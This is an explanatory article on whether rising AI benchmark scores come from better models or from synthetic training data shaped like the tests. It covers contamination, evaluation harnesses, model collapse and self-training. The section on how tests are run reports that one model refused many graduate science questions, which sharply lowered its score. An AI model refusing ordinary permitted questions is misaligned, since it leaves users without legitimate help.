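# Rising AI benchmark scores and synthetic training data: better models or narrower measurement

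## Rising scores, synthetic data and the two readings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. For large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks range from answering multiple-choice science questions to repairing real software. Scores have climbed steeply since 2023. Over the same period, developers have trained models on growing amounts of synthetic data, meaning text, solutions and practice tasks that other models generated.

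Model-written data may have made models more capable, in which case the rising scores roughly reflect rising ability. It may also have moved training closer to the tests, so that scores rise faster than ability. The difference matters outside research because press releases and regulatory filings cite benchmark scores, as Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Ceiling*.

### From a question to a score

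GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models independently, includes a sample question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model must pick the energy difference that would let an observer clearly distinguish them: 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A state's energy is uncertain by about the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that uncertainty is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and 10⁻⁴ is the only option larger than that.

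The prompt instructs the model to reason step by step and to finish with "The correct answer is", followed by a letter in brackets. A program searches the reply for that pattern and compares the letter with the answer key. The score is the share of the 198 questions that match, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. Random guessing scores 25%. The matching is strict enough that Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, has seen models score below the guessing rate because they put their answers in the wrong form.

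This procedure doesn't check how the model arrived at the letter. If the question and its solution were in the training text, a model could reproduce "10⁻⁴" without understanding energy and lifetime, and the program would give it full credit. Vals AI's two versions of the prompt list the options in different orders, so a model that had memorized only the letter could get one of them wrong. A model able to solve 60% of GPQA Diamond that had also memorized 50 of its questions, picked at random, would score about 70%. This is why developers try to keep test items out of training. With a public benchmark such as GPQA, their success depends on how well they filter their data. Some newer benchmarks keep most of their items private.

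### Three score histories

GPQA appeared in late 2023. PhD experts score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already in wide use when the test appeared, gets 30.6% in Vals AI's runs, not far above guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.7% in November 2025. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent series of runs, is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because a score of 96% leaves only seven or eight questions for a better model to improve on.

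There is little sign that developers are overstating their results on GPQA. Epoch AI compared the scores that developers published for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. OpenAI's figure for Astra is 96.0%, slightly below the outside figure.

Scores rose faster in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by professional mathematicians. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) dates its hardest part, Tier 4, to July 2025. The model works with a Python tool and submits a short program that returns its answer, which is either right or wrong. On release day the best model was OpenAI's o4-mini, at 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a forecasting-market page. That is three of 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes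 a run later in 2025 in which GPT-5 Pro solved six, or 13%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists an Epoch AI run from the end of that month in which GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem.

One complication with those figures is that the test changed. A revision in June 2026 corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 private ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Corrections raise scores because a model can match a wrong answer key only by luck. But they cannot account for most of this rise. If GPT-5 Pro had solved all 12 corrected problems on top of its original six, it would have reached 18 of 41, or 44%.

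OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the withheld group. An advantage from access would produce the opposite pattern, though eight problems is a small sample. A perfect score on the revised set would also require solving any problems in it that OpenAI never received.

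The coding scores are the hardest of the three to compare over time. In SWE-bench, the model receives a software project and a description of a fault that a user reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model edits the code, and unit tests, which are small programs that check the software's behavior, are run to check the repair. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues when the benchmark launched in October 2023, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*. That figure is not strictly comparable with most later scores, which refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. On Verified, GPT-5.2 scored 80% in December 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 93.9% in 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5% to 10% of the items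 contain errors, which would put Mythos at about the highest score that is still meaningful.

The issues in SWE-bench Verified are public, so Epoch AI rates the risk that they entered training data as high, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it. Its replacement, SWE-bench Pro, adds commercial code and private items. According to Codesota, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 70% on Verified but only about 23% on Pro. Pro is also harder, so the drop can't be attributed to leakage alone. Scores on Pro then rose too, reaching 55.6% for GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025 and 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

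### Where synthetic data enters training

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage can include material written by a model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Synthetic data at this stage may be rephrased data, which is human text that a model has rewritten in a cleaner or different style, or new writing, such as a textbook chapter on energy levels and lifetimes.

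Fine-tuning comes next and uses a much smaller set of example answers. A developer might ask a strong model for thousands of worked physics problems and train a new model to imitate the solutions. When one model learns from another's outputs, researchers call it distillation.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The tasks themselves are often synthetic. A model can write a new physics problem along with an answer that a program can check, or break working software so that another model can practice repairing it. The attempts of the model being trained then serve as training text, so no human has to write a solution.

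The use of synthetic data has changed since June 2023, when Microsoft researchers published *Textbooks Are All You Need*. The paper described phi-1, a small coding model trained on filtered web pages and on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 did well for its size on tests of short programming problems. Other researchers worried at the time about model collapse, a loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on model output. By the end of 2024, Microsoft was using synthetic data throughout the training of phi-4. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then used R1's outputs to fine-tune smaller models.

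The leading developers now use all three stages but seldom publish what goes into them. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions "targeted training for professional environments". Outsiders cannot tell from this how much of the training data a model wrote, or how closely that data resembled any test. Much of the controlled evidence therefore comes from small or open models, which researchers can retrain on different data.

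### Better models, or training closer to the tests

The optimistic reading has prominent supporters. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is more restrained but also supports this reading. It describes capability as outpacing the benchmarks meant to measure it, and notes that the best models gained 30 points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. When Epoch AI published its corrected mathematics problems, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) likewise interpreted the results as a significant increase in mathematical capability.

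Proponents of this reading argue that a model learns more from a chapter written for clarity, or a solution that a program has checked, than from an average web page. Developers can also produce such material for topics on which people have written little. Its resemblance to a science test is no cause for suspicion, on this view, since science students practice on problems too. Models also now do well on tests that are hard to prepare for. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts models in unfamiliar environments, called Astra's 99.9% a "meaningful step change" and said the model learned more efficiently as well as scoring higher. Some results lie outside any benchmark. OpenAI says Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, when the best previous bound was 240. OpenAI chose which outside comments to print on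 its launch page, but that choice has no bearing on whether the proof is valid.

Sceptics point to incentives, since developers know which scores their rivals will publish and have good reason to prepare for those tests. Synthetic data makes the preparation easy. A model can write thousands of four-option graduate science questions, none copied from GPQA, and a filter that searches for copied text will let them all through. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how models are built, says in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means raising a chosen score, which Lambert considers expensive but well understood, while good new tests are much harder to come by. Esposito and Zhang argue that contaminated benchmarks overstate both models' ability and their rate of progress.

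People who use the models also make this complaint. *跑分狂飙 实测翻车！刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese news report from 快科技 whose headline contrasts soaring scores with failures in use, describes two reactions to the release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted a scathing verdict within eight minutes, and the developer Theo Browne followed with a long post on why he hated the model. These individual impressions carry much less weight than a controlled comparison. But they fit a puzzle that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had raised a year earlier about why models that excel on hard evaluations have had so little economic effect.

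Some people hold a view between the two readings. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and he has studied why they drove progress despite their faults (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). Both readings can also be true of the same model, with some of its gain coming from ability and the rest from other sources.

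### Five parts of a score gain

Esposito and Zhang offer a simple way to write this down. They treat a model's score *s* as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the model's underlying quality, *ξ* is any systematic gap between score and quality, and *ε* is random noise. *B* stands for the validity of the benchmark, so the noise grows as validity declines. In their model, an item contributes most to *B* when its difficulty is close to what the best systems can do, and contributes less the more predictable it has become to developers or models. GPQA Diamond has lost most of its *B* on the first count alone.

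When a new model beats an old one, then, the difference may come from *q*, from *ξ* or from noise. A change in *q* is wider ability. It helps to split the change in *ξ* into four further parts, and the energy-level question shows how they differ:

- **Preparation for the kind of test**: the training data contained many four-option science questions, though none closely related to this one.
- **Similarity to test items**: the data contained a question about two states with other lifetimes, which takes the same step to solve.
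- **Exposure to the items**: the data contained the question itself.
- **Changes in how the test is run**: the newer model had more time to reason, better tools or a more forgiving scoring rule.

Each part implies different results, which one can check on new items written to the same specification, on a control benchmark (a second test of the same ability), and in real work.

| Source of the gain | New items, same benchmark | Control benchmark | Real work |
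|---|---|---|---|
| Wider ability | Gain remains | Gain of similar size | Better or faster results |
| Preparation for the kind of test | Gain remains | Smaller gain, especially if the format differs | Gain only where the work resembles the test |
| Similarity to test items | Gain remains only on items close to the training data | Little gain | Gain on a few familiar problems |
| Exposure to the items | Gain disappears | No gain | No gain |
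| Changes in how the test is run | Gain remains under the new settings, disappears under the old | Gain only if its settings change too | Gain if users get the same tools and limits |

Testing a model on new items cannot by itself show whether a gain comes from wider ability or from preparation for that kind of test, because the gain should remain in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a control benchmark or evidence from real work. The sources of a gain can also overlap, since a synthetic problem that resembles a test item may also teach some physics.

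Changes in how a test is run are the easiest to measure, since researchers can run the same model both ways, and their effects can be large. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when a second model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Scores on coding tests depend heavily on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits through which a model takes the test. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini went from 38.3% with a bare command line to 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex software, while the full GPT-5.4 gained only about four points. Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, with no change to the models.

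Such differences make it hard even to identify the record score. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, found three best scores for SWE-bench Pro in September 2026: 89.9% among results that developers reported, 61.5% on a standardized public set and 51.5% on a private one. The top model was not the same on all three lists, so the spread reflects which models were included as well as how each test was run.

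An example from OpenAI's launch page shows why the table refers to gains rather than levels. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because both models might have seen old flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Both scores fell sharply, to 39.0% and 5.5%, but Astra's lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5. If the lead had come from exposure to the old flaws, it should have shrunk or vanished. The fall in both scores is harder to interpret, because the recent flaws may have been more difficult to exploit.

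## How model-written data improves or degrades a model

A model that writes training text can draw only on what it learned earlier and what its instructions contain. Training it on its own output adds no new facts and exposes it to its own mistakes again. If synthetic data improves a model, the improvement must come from another source, which may be human text that the writing model reworked, a program that checks answers, a stronger model, or a presentation that makes the material easier to learn.

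### Four ways to make training data

Rephrasing starts from an existing web page. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, had a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) rewrite pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One page advertised a cooling unit for old Porsches in broken catalog phrases, with the title repeated three times. The model rewrote it once as clean paragraphs in the style of Wikipedia and once as questions and answers. All the facts come from the page, and the rewriting puts them in a format that is easier to learn from. Rewriting can also add errors. In the question-and-answer version, the answer to a question about the size of the standard unit's cooling area is "100% more cooling area than the stock unit".

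Textbook-style text keeps much less of its source. In the same study, the model turned a web page into an outline for a ten-chapter book, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. The chapters therefore mostly restate what the model had already learned, with explanations and exercises that may help another model learn it. One sample outline, for a book about the Baltimore Orioles baseball team, wrongly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's two training fields, and a chapter written from it would repeat the mistake. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* describes a method that keeps more information from human writing by extracting concepts from several documents and recombining them into new material.

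Developers can also sample many solutions to a problem and keep only those that pass a check. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tried this on a problem in linear algebra, predicting the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices. A network trained on 200,000 examples came within 2% of the right answer in 67% of cases. It then produced answers for 12 million matrices, and a checker kept the roughly one in five that were within 1% of the truth. A network trained on those answers reached 95% on the same measure. The new information came from the checker's selection. This checker already had every true answer, so one could have trained a network on those directly. The method is more useful where checking a solution is easier than finding one, as it often is with computer programs.

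In distillation, the information comes from a stronger teacher. R1's solutions, for example, gave DeepSeek's smaller models reasoning steps they could not reliably have produced themselves. This can explain how weaker models catch up, but not how the best model improves. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ask who should write the data for a model with no stronger teacher.

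If this account of the sources is right, the writing model's ability should matter little in rephrasing, where the facts come from the source page, and more in textbook writing, where the model has to supply them. The evidence roughly fits. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model produced better rephrased text than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion, and did worse on the Wikipedia-style version. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit beyond 1 billion parameters for most prompts. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024) tested textbook-style writing that started from topics rather than full pages, and found that models learned more from text by GPT-4o than from text by the weaker GPT-3.5. The paper links this difference to the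 greater variety of GPT-4o's writing, so knowledge may not be the whole reason.

### The same loss with less training

To find out whether synthetic text makes a better model, one would like a measure that no amount of test preparation can improve. The closest thing to it is validation loss. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is

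*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over *N* tokens. A model that gives every correct token one chance in ten has a loss of 2.30. At one chance in eight the loss is 2.08. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, *e* to the power *L*, which is 10 in the first case and 8 in the second. Validation loss is the loss on text held out of training. It involves no questions, no answer key and no answer format, so practice on a kind of test doesn't lower it.

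Kang and colleagues used this measure to compare more than 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Their held-out text covered 14 sources, including patents, court documents, medical papers and film subtitles, plus a separate set of Wikipedia articles. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds natural web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text. Models trained only on textbook-style text had a notably higher loss on many of the sources. When textbook-style text made up a third of the mixture, models overtook those trained on natural text after about 20 billion tokens, but when it made up two thirds, they stayed behind.

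A tenfold speed-up corresponds to a smaller difference in loss than one might think. For a model of fixed size, the researchers fitted the loss to

*L*(*D*) = *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *D* is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. The curve flattens as *D* grows, so at large budgets even a slight drop in loss is worth a great deal of extra data.

The word counts in the study partly explain why a mixture of natural and rephrased text beat either one alone. Rephrased text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web, and words that were common in the held-out text but rare in training caused high losses. Natural text covers more of those words, while rephrased text presents its content more clearly. The best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30%, and for textbooks it was often below 5% in the smaller runs.

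The speed-up is some of the best evidence that synthetic data can make a model better at something broader than a test. Similarity between the rewritten text and the held-out text doesn't seem to explain it, though this is a fair worry because of the Wikipedia-style prompt and the presence of Wikipedia among the held-out sources. Of all the training sets, raw Common Crawl was closest to the held-out text in word frequencies, yet it didn't produce the lowest loss. Leading developers may not see a speed-up of the same size, because they filter their web pages heavily and the comparison used unfiltered ones. Rephrasing may have done some of what a good filter would do. The largest models were also tiny by the standards of 2026, and synthetic text looked less favorable when the researchers extended their curves to larger models than when they extended them to more data.

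### What changes when the measure is a benchmark

Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, started with filtered web pages and compared training mixtures by their average score on 12 benchmarks. Their standard model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased. Training on the filtered pages alone gave an average of 11.8. Mixing in Wikipedia-style paraphrases raised it to 13.1, and mixing in pages rewritten as math problems raised it to 15.3. Training on DCLM, the best existing web collection they tested, gave 13.8. Replacing half of the good pages with tutorials rewritten from low-quality ones also raised the average, from 11.8 to 13.0.

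These gains are real but very uneven across the tests. With the best writing model, pages rewritten as tables raised the score on SQuAD v2 by 18.7 points over DCLM. SQuAD v2 consists of questions about passages, and the table prompt tells the writing model to end each table with a question and an answer about it. Because SQuAD v2 is one of 12 tests, its increase alone added about 1.6 points to the average. The typical gain in the average across four formats with that writing model was 2.8 points. The rewritten pages did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with "benchmark-format alignment", and some of their gain looks like such alignment.

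The two studies also differ on how much synthetic text works best. The one that measured loss found the best share was around 30%, while the one that measured benchmark scores found that they peaked at 60% to 80%. The studies used different prompts, writing models and web pages, which could explain the gap. Another possible explanation is that question-like text keeps raising benchmark scores beyond the point where it helps a model predict ordinary writing. If so, a developer who tuned the mixture on benchmarks would choose more synthetic text than one who tuned it on loss.

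The same caution applies to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report on models of up to 8 billion parameters by DatologyAI, a company that sells training data. In its best result, a model trained 7.7 times faster than it did on web text. That is similar to the figure from Kang's group, but DatologyAI measured benchmark accuracy, which can rise because a model has become familiar with the test format as well as because it has learned more.

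Variety mattered more than neatness. When Niklaus and colleagues inspected math problems written by two small models, every sample from Qwen 3 had a complete problem and solution, compared with 68% of those from SmolLM2. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 texts began with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. The researchers attribute the lower scores from Qwen's text to this repetition, which they call template collapse, though SmolLM2's own training on rewriting may also have contributed to the difference. Chen and colleagues similarly found that covering more topics helped models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but too many texts on the same topic hurt them. The benefit of generating more text from a given source also seems to be limited. In the math experiments in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data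 for Language Models*, the gains shrank as the synthetic data approached 300 billion tokens.

### How a model loses variety

Model collapse is the extreme case of lost variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) traces it to three errors that build up over successive generations of models. A finite sample leaves out rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model.

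Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose people's heights average 170 centimeters with a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10). The first "model" is just an average and a variance, computed from ten measured people. It generates ten new heights from a bell curve with those two values. A second model learns from the generated heights, a third from the second model's output, and so on. Ten heights lie closer to their own average than to the average of the distribution they came from, so the variance computed from them (dividing by ten) is on average only nine tenths of that distribution's variance. The expected variance therefore shrinks by a tenth with each generation.

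If every model keeps all the earlier heights, including the ten real ones, and adds each new batch to them, the second model loses only a fortieth of the remaining variance, the third a ninetieth, and the *t*-th 1/(10*t*²). These losses shrink so fast that their total stays small.

| Model in the sequence | Expected variance if new data replace old | Expected variance if new data join old |
|---|---|---|
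| 1st | 90 | 90 |
| 2nd | 81 | 88 |
| 5th | 59 | 86 |
| 10th | 35 | 85 |
| 50th | 0.5 | 85 |

Rare cases are affected most. In the original population, about one person in 44 is taller than 190 centimeters. If the average stayed at 170 centimeters but the variance fell to that of the tenth model under replacement, only about one person in 2,800 would be that tall.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, prove that with *n* heights per round the expected variance under accumulation settles at the original variance times

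sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

which gives 84 for the example. A better formula doesn't rescue the replacement method. Dividing by nine instead of ten removes the bias in each estimate, but the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, because every random error passes in full to the next generation.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, published in 2024, had pointed out that most earlier studies assumed new data replace the old rather than being added to them. Kazdan and colleagues then compared the two approaches in the settings that had made collapse famous. In one, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, over ten rounds. The loss on real data rose when each round's output replaced the previous data and stayed stable when it was added to them. Because training on a growing dataset takes more computing power each round, they also tried training on a fixed-size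 sample of the accumulated data. Performance worsened slowly and usually leveled off.

Accumulation prevents a collapse, but it doesn't by itself make synthetic data useful. When the same researchers fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding a modest number of synthetic ones lowered its loss. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised the loss. The researchers did not filter the synthetic text for quality, which a developer would do.

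Some theorists are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof, for simplified regression models, that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further data from helping. Kang and colleagues tested the prediction on language models over a single generation. They saw no such pattern with rephrased text, but textbook-style text behaved much as the theory predicts. That difference makes sense if a model is protected by the amount of human information that survives in the data. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, extend this idea by having a model edit individual tokens in human text instead of writing whole texts. They show mathematically that the error then stays within a fixed limit.

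### Training a model on its own text

Nakamura and colleagues tested the simplest form of self-training on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens, either without a prompt or by continuing a few words of real text, and then trained on its own output.

The average score on six benchmarks fell in every setting, by 0.9 to 2.2 points after three rounds. Perplexity on the original training text generally rose, and in one series the smaller model's went from 11.0 to 11.8. The larger model's perplexity fell once, after the first round of one series, but rose in a separate run of the same comparison. Keeping only texts of low, middling or high perplexity, as measured by the model itself, didn't raise the average benchmark score above its starting point either.

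A control run makes it unlikely that the extra training itself caused the decline. Training on a billion tokens from the collection that OLMo-2's developers had used for a later stage of training raised the smaller model's average from 59.9 to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3. Training the larger model on its own text had lowered its average to 64.5. In comparisons of samples, GPT-4o rated the original training text above the synthetic text by a wide margin that grew with each round.

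"Collapse" is a strong word for a loss of two points, and the experiment ran for only three rounds. Still, it shows what happens when no outside information enters the process. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, it is because people have designed prompts and filters that bring in such information.

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) seems to contradict them. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote solutions to coding problems and trained on them, without any check that they worked. Its score on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. But the setup differed, because the model was solving problems rather than writing freely, and the researchers limited its sampling to the more likely tokens. Training on such samples may teach a model to avoid its own unlikely mistakes, which would bring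 out ability it already had. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that unfiltered self-training can make a model worse, but that strict self-checking before training helps across several domains. In that method, the model spends extra computation on generating and checking several solutions. Training then makes the better ones easier to produce in a single attempt, so the model gets better at using what it knows without learning new facts.

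### What a checker changes

An outside checker gives more dependable results. Feng and colleagues work out how good the checker must be in a simplified mathematical setting. Their condition amounts to saying that more correct examples than wrong ones must pass. If a checker passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the generator needs to be right only slightly more than 10% of the time. The final model can then be as good as one trained on perfect labels, even though most of the generator's answers were wrong.

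A more capable model isn't always a better checker. In an experiment on news summaries, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write summaries and compared several ways of choosing which ones to train on. Choosing at random led to collapse. Choosing those closest to the human summaries produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to choose the training summaries didn't help.

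When a model trains on its own output, how strictly that output is filtered can matter more than how much is generated. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes a model that learned to write computer games by training on its own attempts, but only those that passed a strict test of whether the game launched. Its gains accumulated over successive rounds, and it beat its starting version, which had learned from supervised examples, on all 25 held-out tasks. Eight attempts per task under the strict test produced better results than 32 under a looser one. The model learns to produce whatever passes the test, though, so a game that launches may still be dull.

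The pattern is general enough that theorists have studied it. *Escaping Collapse* (Babakniya, 2025) develops a mathematical framework for how much curation a model needs to keep improving. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a checked subset of synthetic data did better than models trained on all of it, and in some settings better than models trained on the full human-written dataset. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of signal, but it comes from a grader instead of a filter.

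### What steady scores can rule out

Scores on tests such as GPQA Diamond kept rising while developers added synthetic data to every stage of training. This is hard to reconcile with catastrophic collapse, at least in the abilities those tests measure. It is weaker evidence that synthetic data caused the rise, because models also grew and were trained with more computation. It also can't show whether the same models would have done even better with more human text. Testing that requires controlled comparisons like those Kang's and Nakamura's groups ran on much smaller models.

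A model can also lose rare knowledge while its scores stay steady. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that collapse cuts off the rare end of a distribution instead of weakening everything equally, and that a language model can stay fluent while its facts deteriorate. Suppose 2% of a test's questions concern rare subjects, and a model's accuracy on them falls from 60% to 30%. Its overall score drops by 0.6 points, about one question on GPQA Diamond. The smaller OLMo-2 model may show the beginning of such a loss. Over three rounds of writing from nothing, its score on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, fell from 29.0 to 26.0, while its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU barely moved, from 59.8 to 59.4. The larger model didn't show this contrast.

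Accuracy also does not measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers measure calibration by sorting answers into ten confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, argue that worsening calibration is an early warning of degradation. They fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters on mixtures with up to 50% unfiltered synthetic text. In one test on grade-school math problems, with 30% synthetic text, the average gap grew from 8 to 14 points after the first round, while accuracy fell only from 24.1% to 23.8%.

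However, the same paper elsewhere reports an accuracy of 19.3% for that model, task and mixture. If that figure is correct, accuracy had already fallen by a fifth, and calibration was not an early warning. A model can become overconfident without getting more answers wrong, but this experiment is weak evidence that synthetic data makes calibration worsen before accuracy falls.

Loss of variety is easy to miss because a test that takes one answer per question gives full credit to a model that solves every problem in the same way. In experiments by Du and colleagues, an index of variety in the model's output fell from 0.72 to 0.58 over three rounds, but they report that it fell along with accuracy, not before it. Nakamura and colleagues also measured the variety of OLMo-2's synthetic text and found no consistent relationship between it and the decline in scores.

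## Preparing a model for the kind of test

Rewriting web pages to end in SQuAD-style questions is a mild form of "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the kind of test during training, but not the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. After comparing 56 open models, they concluded that this practice explains most of the lead that newer models held over older ones with the same training compute.

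### How developers prepare a model

The simplest way to prepare a model for a kind of test is to include questions and answers in its pretraining data. Base models, which have only been pretrained, used to learn mostly from web pages, books and code. Technical reports from late 2023 onward describe adding instruction data, which consists of example requests and good responses. Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo all had instruction data in their pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote part of its pretraining text as questions and answers.

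Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of test without writing any questions. The teams behind Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose their data mixtures after extensively comparing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. A model trained on a mixture with more exam-preparation websites will probably do better on exam-style benchmarks, so a developer may choose that mixture without intending to teach exam technique. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automated version, which ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to any example, so the method selects material that suits the kind of test, not just copies of its questions.

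The effect of question-like data varies a lot. In *Large-Scale Diverse Synthesis for Mid-Training* (2025), further training on a mixture that included synthetic questions and answers improved Llama 3 8B by an average of 12.74% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its Chinese counterpart. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared training on real web text, on synthetic questions made from the same pages, and on a mixture of the two. The three trial models averaged between 43.9% and 44.1% on six benchmarks. The developers chose the real text because the model trained on it scored slightly higher on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

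NVIDIA has been unusually open about how it prepares a model for benchmarks. Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of practice questions separate from the test. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an open model with 550 billion parameters, NVIDIA generated new questions from these practice questions, not from the test itself, and matched their structure, difficulty and answer format. In a trial run, adding what the company calls "benchmark-oriented synthetic data" raised the score on GPQA from 30.8% to 41.9% and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 64.8% to 66.6%. Some of the generated answers included relevant knowledge and reasoning, so the model may have learned science as well as the format.

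Its smaller predecessor, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), was trained on data closer to a benchmark's content. NVIDIA extracted 91 programming concepts from the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and used them to generate about 15 million problems with solutions. Developers can also pass on this kind of preparation when others reuse their data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on an earlier NVIDIA collection that includes "MMLU-style" questions.

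### Why the researchers do not call it cheating

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think training on the test task is acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. The organizers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up. Predicting the next word of a web page is very different from answering a question, and much legitimate research aims to close that gap. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably detect what a model has trained on.

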